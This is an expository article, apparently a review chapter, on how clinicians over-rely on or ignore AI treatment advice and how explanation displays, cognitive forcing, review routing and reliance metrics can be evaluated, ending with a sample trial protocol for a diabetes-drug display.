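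An individual case can look more impressive than the average. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and calls the defect "something I would have missed on any other day". If such a benefit is rare, the trial could easily have missed it, but one story is not enough to tell how often it happens.

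### Ignored alerts and harmful advice

Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the officers received no extra incentives to respond to the alerts, which may be closer to how most hospitals would use such a tool.

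Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up therefore does not ensure that they change the plan. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened during the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts.

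Clinicians can also follow alerts that are wrong. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request advice. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In another 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final notes. The later version of the system may give better advice, but evaluations of an alert system need to count the errors it introduces as well as those it prevents.

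A green tick can also mislead. At the eye clinic of Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, software colours photographs of the retina green, yellow or red according to how many signs of diabetic eye disease it finds. *If I Had All the Time in the World* is based on interviews with seven ophthalmologists and observations of three of them at work. When all of a patient's images were green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor recalled a large tumour on an image labelled green. The software was not built to detect tumours, so green meant only that it had found no signs of diabetic eye disease.

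AI Consult's green covers far more, but it doesn't prove that a plan is sound either. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 54.0% where it was yellow and 68.1% where it was red.

### Asking for the clinician's own plan first

An AI-generated plan can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. One way to counter this is cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with members of the public. In different versions, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the versions that helped most.

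Radiologists have since tried the first of these steps. *If I Had All the Time in the World* summarises an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists either saw the AI's reading together with an X-ray or had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's reading. Those who entered a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less and found it less useful, but took about the same time. Less agreement does not by itself show that their decisions were better.

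Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with a language model. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases in an hour. The task was diagnosis, but the physicians also had to list next steps for evaluating the patient. Some saw a customised GPT-4's opinion before answering. The others answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its opinion, and kept their answers or revised them.

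The system could also produce a synthesis of the two opinions, which listed each possible diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, and the evidence for and against it. The synthesis appeared right after the AI's opinion for physicians who answered first and was optional for the others.

| | AI's opinion first | Physician's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
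| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

Physicians scored 75% before they got help from the AI, so both orders improved their answers. The differences in overall score and time between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

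That does not mean showing the AI's plan first is safer. GPT-4 alone scored 87% (90% according to the abstract), so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. With a less accurate system, the same influence could lower them. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's opinions, so the trial does not measure how often physicians accepted a bad opinion when they saw it before answering or after. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

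The bottom row of the table shows that when the model had already seen the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list was much more likely to contain all of them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Anchoring had unexpectedly affected the AI as well as the people. If a clinician proposed metformin because of the eGFR of 52, a system like this might repeat that recommendation. Software can avoid this by producing its plan before it receives the clinician's, then comparing the two.

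A comparison such as "You: repeat the kidney test first. AI: start metformin today" takes seconds to read and shows the clinician which decision needs more thought. But it gives no warning when both plans contain the same error. The trial also didn't test the synthesis separately from the rest of the system, and the model failed to display it in 10% of cases where physicians answered first.

### Time to think

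The Danish ophthalmologists objected to such steps mainly because they did not have time for them. Their patients wait at the hospital for results, and the doctor has an hour to finish each screening. Six ophthalmologists tried a prototype that hid the AI's labels until they had recorded a diagnosis. If they found an abnormality, they also had to write down their reasons. If they found nothing and the AI had found something, the prototype showed them what the AI had found.

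One doctor said having the AI's answer from the start made it possible to "shortcut looking through all the images". Another said of writing down reasons, "from an efficiency point of view—no thanks". Three of the six doctors doubted that their diagnoses could get any more accurate.

Four of the six doctors thought being shown an abnormality they had missed was the most helpful step. This step interrupts only when the doctor and the AI disagree, so it takes little time in most cases. Some doctors disliked feeling that software was checking their work, particularly when they considered it less capable than themselves. The researchers recommend using such steps periodically rather than for every patient. They asked for opinions and did not measure accuracy or time. In Fogliato's experiment, radiologists were no slower when they answered before seeing the AI's output.

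The objection is stronger for treatment plans. A provisional reading of an X-ray can be a few words, but a full plan has many parts. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without GPT-4 spent about 11.5 minutes on each case. If clinicians had to work through a case themselves before seeing an AI-generated plan, the AI would save them little or no time.

A quicker version would have clinicians record only their most important decision. Before seeing the metformin plan, they could answer two questions: which drug they would choose and what could make it unsafe. Kidney function is an obvious answer to the second, and thinking of it might prompt them to check the date of the eGFR. None of these studies tested such short questions with a treatment plan.

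### Sending only some plans for full review

In routing, a score determines how much checking each plan gets. Plans with low confidence or high risk get a full review, and the rest get a brief look. This could address the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, but only if the hospital accepts that a brief look is enough for some plans and does not hold clinicians responsible for details it told them to skip.

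The number of faulty plans that reviewers miss depends on how well the score separates good plans from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and the hospital can fully review 200. A full review takes five minutes and catches 80% of faulty plans, while a brief look takes one minute and catches 20%.

| How well the score separates plans | Faulty plans sent to full review | Faulty plans given a brief look | Errors that escape |
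|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| Moderately well | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Very well | 45 | 5 | 13 |

In the middle row, full review misses 6 of its 30 faulty plans and the brief look misses 16 of its 20, for a total of 22. In general,

errors that escape = faulty plans × [*s* × 0.2 + (1 − *s*) × 0.8],

where *s* is the share of faulty plans that the score sends to full review.

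Fully reviewing all 1,000 plans would take 83 hours and let 10 errors through. Routing takes 30 hours in every row of the table, a saving of nearly two-thirds. Compared with full review, the number of extra errors that reach patients is three with a very good score and 24 with a useless one. The hospital can easily see the time saved on a timesheet, but it may never discover the extra errors.

Confidence scores can work badly for this task. For example, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in most of its wrong answers to medical exam questions. If a hospital fully reviewed only the answers with confidence below 90%, it would review about 7% of all answers, and these would include 57 of the 237 wrong ones.

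AI Consult's colours distinguish visits with treatment errors from those without better than chance, but not well enough to decide on their own which visits need full review. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of green visits and half of yellow ones, and all of these would be missed if only visits that ended in red went to full review. Many of those errors may have been minor, such as incomplete advice to the patient, but the colours alone would not show which.

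Routing can also make the brief look less effective, because clinicians may pay less attention to a plan they know is labeled low-risk, as the Danish doctors did with green images. If the brief look caught only 5% of faulty plans instead of 20%, the number of missed errors in the middle row would rise from 22 to 25.

A score should also account for harm. A plan with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake deserves more attention than one with a 20% chance of a trivial mistake, but ranking by confidence alone would give the second plan priority.

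Fixed rules can catch some problems that scores miss. The software that Zhang and colleagues built labels each patient urgent, needing attention or stable. If the patient has missed an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings, a rule makes the case urgent regardless of the other data. A similar rule for treatment plans could require full review of any new drug that the kidneys clear if the patient's last eGFR is more than three months old. This rule would send the metformin plan to full review even without access to the newer eGFR of 28, but it would also send many sound plans. The hospital would have to choose the age limit itself.

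To find out how many errors get missed, a hospital has to fully review a random sample of the plans that got only a brief look. In the middle row of the example, 20 of those 800 plans (2.5%) are faulty. A sample of 40 would contain one faulty plan on average, but about a third of such samples would contain none and make the score look perfect. The hospital would need to check several hundred plans to reliably tell a moderate score from a very good one.

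## How explanation tools are tested for usefulness

A display is useful if it helps clinicians make better decisions and the improvement is worth the extra time the display takes to use. Many tests measure something easier to assess, such as whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works or whether people like it. Neither measure shows whether a clinician would notice, for example, that a metformin plan uses an old kidney test result.

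### Levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into computer checks without people, simple tasks for lay people, and real tasks for experts. For treatment-planning software, expert tests range from written cases to trials with patients. Developers can also run the software alongside real care without using its plans to treat patients.

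| Level | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer checks | Whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour | Whether anyone understands or uses it |
| Lay people, simple tasks | Whether people can read the format | Whether a clinician would catch a bad plan |
| Clinicians, vignettes | Whether the display changes decisions, including when the plan is wrong | Behaviour with real patients, interruptions and rare errors |
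| Silent running | How often plans and displays are faulty on current records | Any effect on clinicians |
| Trials in practice | Effects on care, time and health | Which part of the tool caused them, unless the groups differ only in the display |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automated checks most suitable for types of explanation that have already helped people in experiments. They suggest giving lay people tasks such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. For tests with experts, they recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones that people wrote. For example, a pharmacist might write that "the last eGFR is eight months old", which would be hard for most software to improve on.

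In silent running, the software produces plans for current patients but doesn't show them to clinicians. Penda did something similar when AI Consult checked the control group's visits without showing its responses. A hospital could use this stage to measure how often a display is blank or depends on an outdated result, before any patient is at risk.

Trials in clinical practice come closest to testing whether explanation tools are useful, but most compare a whole system with no system. The patient outcome trial of AI Consult, for example, cannot separate the effect of the system's colours from the effect of its other features.

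Developers can also learn a lot before any formal test by building prototypes and watching people use them. After following a hospital project for 18 months, Sporsem and colleagues concluded that this is the best way to discover what clinicians need. Observation can reveal early that clinicians are misreading a chart, but it won't prove that a display improves decisions.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
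|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings after use | People can like a display that misleads them |
| Understanding | Ask what the system would recommend at an eGFR of 35 | Someone can understand the model and still misjudge its plan |
| Decisions when the system is right | Share of sound plans approved | Approving everything scores 100% |
| Decisions when the system is wrong | Share of faulty plans corrected | Rejecting everything can score very well |
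| Time | Minutes per plan | A faster review may be a careless one |
| Workload | NASA-TLX | Some effort is useful |
| Patient outcomes | Harm, hospital admissions, blood glucose | Rare harms require very large trials |

Researchers need both measures of decision quality, because a clinician can do well on either one without judging any plan.

Asking people for ratings is a poor substitute for measuring what they do, as the sepsis dosing experiment showed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

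### Switching and keeping

A clinician who approves a good plan may have learned something from it, or may have intended to do the same thing anyway. To tell these apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates, which have longer names in the paper:

switch rate = times the person switched to the right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

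keep rate = times the person kept the right decision / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

The physicians who used CORA, the system that cites dermatology sources, switched answers in 110 of the 171 cases where switching was right and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 where keeping it was right. Both rates are about 64%, compared with 100% for a perfect user.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 members of the public, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, the switch rate was 39%, compared with 30% without highlights. The keep rate was 69% with highlights and 72% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

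Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, which is a serious gap for treatment plans. A clinician who saw only the eGFR of 52 would probably also choose metformin, so neither rate would count the approval as a failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. Researchers who report all eight can show how often people correct a mistake they share with the AI.

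Asking people to make a decision before they see the AI's advice can change how they respond to it, since this is a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method, so their results may not apply to a clinic that shows the plan immediately. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people rather than experts or experienced users.

### Higher accuracy with more harm from bad advice

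Suppose clinicians make 100 treatment decisions with an AI system that is right in 80 of them. On their own, the clinicians would be right 60% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. An explanation makes them follow the AI more often:

| First decision and advice | Cases | Right in the end, plan only | Right in the end, plan and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
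| Clinician wrong, AI right | 32 | 16 (switch rate 50%) | 24 (switch rate 75%) |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 12 | 9 (keep rate 75%) | 6 (keep rate 50%) |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 78 |

Accuracy rises by five points, so the explanation would look like a success if a study reported only accuracy. But the clinicians have not become better at recognising bad advice, and the number of patients for whom it turns a correct decision into a wrong one doubles from three to six.

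The change in accuracy is

(cases with clinician wrong, AI right) × (change in switch rate) + (cases with clinician right, AI wrong) × (change in keep rate).

In the table, this is 32 × 0.25 − 12 × 0.25 = 5. If the AI were right in only 50 cases, it would be 20 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.25 = −2.5, so the same explanation would lower accuracy. A display that passes a test with an accurate system could therefore do harm in a hospital where the system is less accurate.

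In the experimental results of *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher switch rate than those who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower keep rate than those who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people corrected wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

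### What healthcare studies have measured

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. In 75 of them, the participants included people with medical training, some of whom were students. The average study had 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

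| What researchers measured | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence | 22 |
| Cognitive load | 20 (5 with NASA-TLX) |
| Time | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |
| Patient outcomes | Not on the review's list |

Even the figure for understanding is weaker than it seems, because researchers in 17 studies only asked people whether they understood. Researchers tested understanding with a questionnaire in just two studies.

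The figure for reliance makes the gap look larger than it is, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine and put studies of whether people changed their decisions in another category. Still, no measure on their list separates performance with correct advice from performance with wrong advice. They also excluded experiments with simulated AI, a common way to plant errors, so the antidepressant experiment would not have qualified.

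Experience had inconsistent effects across the studies. In one, the most experienced participants gained the most from explanations and the least experienced lost the most, the reverse of the pattern in the insulin study. The reviewers therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of experience.

### When an average hides people who do worse

An experiment at the University of Oxford shows why individual results matter too. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. This is a measurement task rather than a treatment decision. The participants assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart.

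| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and AI estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, AI estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| AI alone | 9.4 days |

The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of images from the model's training data. It reduced the error by 1.4 days on average, which could be due to chance. Six participants improved, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, while the other four got worse, by 0.4 to 4.6 days.

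Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who later rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve, but a hospital would have those ratings only after introducing the display.

The smallest changes may be due to chance, and because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could have affected the results. Ten participants are too few to estimate what share of clinicians would do worse. But the experiment does show that a study should report both the average and how many participants got worse.

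Nicolson and colleagues also offer a way to measure reliance on numbers, which suits drug doses. Weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the AI's number:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

If a clinician first plans 10 units of insulin, sees an AI recommendation of 20 and settles on 12, the weight of advice is (10 − 12) / (10 − 20) = 0.2. Researchers judge whether the change was appropriate by checking whether the clinician's first dose or the AI's was closer to the best dose. If the best dose was 13 units, the clinician was off by three and the AI by seven, so moving towards the AI counts as over-reliance, even though the final dose of 12 is better than the original 10. Researchers who use this measure should also report the error in the final dose.

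### Why the AI alone must be a comparison

In the glaucoma study by Gomez and colleagues, AI raised the 87 optometrists' accuracy from 51% to 60%. The AI alone was 80% accurate, so the optometrists would have scored 20 points higher by accepting every recommendation.

The design, which Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, makes it possible to see where those points went. Each optometrist judged 20 cases, five without AI and five with each of three displays. The AI was wrong about one case in every five. The paper gives the overall rate of agreement with the AI and the rate for wrong advice, from which the rate for right advice follows:

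| Display | Final accuracy | Followed right advice (calculated) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Three most influential features | 60% | 75% | 92% |
| Score for each risk factor | 62% | 78% | 85% |

With every display, the optometrists followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they therefore caught few of its mistakes and mostly replaced good recommendations with worse ones.

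That conclusion depends on only four cases in which the advice was wrong. The researchers chose them because two models had both misjudged them, so the cases may have been misleading for anyone.

The comparison also favoured the AI. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would be 80% accurate, but on a larger set of patients the two models scored 77% and 71%. A referral counted as right if it matched the timing of surgery in the patient's record, which the models had been trained to predict. An optometrist could therefore make a sensible referral and still be marked wrong. A fair comparison with the AI alone needs a definition of "right" that is independent of the AI's training target.

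### Judging treatment without one right answer

Such a definition is especially hard to find for treatment, because several plans may be acceptable. Researchers have four main options.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Specialists discuss each case and agree on what is acceptable | Confident members can dominate, and a consensus hides disagreement |
| Several reference decisions | Specialists decide separately, and a plan earns credit for each one it matches | An unusual but better plan scores badly |
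| Seeded errors | Researchers put a known mistake into a sound plan | It covers only the mistakes they thought of |
| Outcomes | Researchers follow patients after treatment | Harm is rare, slow to appear and has many causes |

The insulin study relied on an agreed dose, and the antidepressant experiment relied on specialists' ratings of each drug. Both methods are weaker when the record is incomplete. Specialists who saw only the eGFR of 52 would approve the metformin plan, and the study would count a clinician as wrong for questioning it. The specialists need to see information that the AI system did not have.

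Planting errors in treatment plans lets researchers test a display without deciding which plan is best, because clinicians can agree that an error such as starting metformin at an eGFR of 28 is wrong. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. This method also can't show whether a display helps clinicians choose between two sound plans.

Outcomes matter most to patients, but they are rarely practical for testing one display. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about

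16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients in each group, where *p* is the share who come to harm and *d* is the change the trial should be able to detect. Suppose 5% of plans are faulty, a display helps clinicians catch an extra 10% of those, and one in ten missed errors harms someone. The display would then prevent harm in 0.05% of patients. If 2% come to harm without it, the trial would need about 1.2 million patients in each group. Seeded errors are therefore the more realistic main measure for a display, while outcome trials suit whole systems.

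### The DECIDE-AI guideline

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live care. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in the consensus process.

The checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers following it describe the medical problem and current practice, the intended patients and users, how the system will fit into care, and how they expect it to affect patients. The abstract should also cover safety and the human factors studied.

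Two companion guidelines cover larger trials. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol and CONSORT-AI to the report of results, including how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and what errors occurred. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that researchers should record how clinicians review, override and act on recommendations from the start, even before the model has proved accurate.

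Reporting guidelines such as DECIDE-AI make a study easier to judge, but a report could follow them closely and still describe a study too small to detect harm.

### A protocol for one display

Suppose a hospital wants to test a display for diabetes drug plans that shows the date of each test result and the findings that would change the plan. For the metformin plan, the display would show "eGFR 52, eight months ago; do not start below 30". The numbers in this protocol are suggestions.

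The researchers recruit 180 clinicians who regularly prescribe diabetes drugs and randomly assign 60 to each of three groups. One group sees only the plan. Another sees the plan with the sentence "Check that results are up to date before approving." The third sees the plan with the display. The researchers compare the second and third groups to test whether the display does more than a one-sentence reminder. They also score the AI alone, as if clinicians had approved every plan unchanged.

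In the first of two sessions, clinicians choose a drug, a dose and any test to do beforehand for each case, without AI. At least four weeks later, they review AI-generated plans for the same cases in a different order. The researchers can then calculate switch and keep rates without making clinicians commit to an answer just before they see the plan. Some clinicians will remember cases, but this should affect all three groups equally.

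There are 24 cases, of which 18 have sound plans and six (25%) have a seeded error. Five independent specialists see the full record, and at least four must agree that each plan is sound or seriously faulty. The display should help with three of the errors:

- an old kidney result, with a newer one elsewhere in the record
- an old kidney result, with no newer one available
- a contrast scan next week that the plan ignores

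The other three problems are a wrong dose, a drug the patient is recorded as allergic to, and a missing follow-up test. They test whether the display distracts from problems it does not cover.

A 25% error rate is much higher than a hospital should accept in practice. At 5%, each clinician would have to review 120 plans to encounter six errors. The higher rate will probably make clinicians more alert than usual, so the study may overestimate how many errors they would catch at work.

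The main measure is the share of seeded errors that clinicians correct. With 360 reviews of faulty plans in each group, the study should reliably detect a rise from 60% to 75%, but not one from 60% to 65%. The specialists judge whether any changes to sound plans made them worse, without knowing which group made them. The researchers also record switch and keep rates, time per plan, NASA-TLX scores, and corrections of errors that the clinician had also made in the first session. Finally, they count how many clinicians in each group did worse with the AI than alone.

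The comparison with the AI alone has to use a realistic error rate, which the hospital can estimate by running the system silently and having specialists check a sample of plans. For every 100 plans, the net number that review improves is

100 × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*],

where *e* is the share of plans that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty plans that clinicians correct, and *w* is the share of sound plans that they make worse. If clinicians correct 70% of faulty plans and spoil 2% of sound ones, review improves a net 1.6 plans per 100 at an error rate of 5%. At 1%, it makes a net 1.3 plans worse, although it could still be worthwhile if the errors it corrects are more serious than the ones it introduces.

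Before the first session, the researchers publish a rule for dropping the display. They drop it if any of these is true in comparison with the reminder group:

1. The share of seeded errors that clinicians correct rises by less than 10 percentage points, or the 95% confidence interval for the rise includes zero.
2. Clinicians correct at least 5 points fewer of the errors that the display does not cover.
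3. The keep rate falls by at least 5 points, or clinicians make sound plans worse at least 2 points more often.
4. At the realistic error rate, each extra error caught takes more than five hours of clinicians' time.

A fall of 5 points can happen by chance in groups of this size, so the rule will sometimes reject a harmless display. The rule does not include satisfaction, so a display that fails is rejected even if its ratings are good.

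The hospital should recheck the display against the five-hour limit after every upgrade, because catching each additional error takes longer as the AI's errors become rarer.
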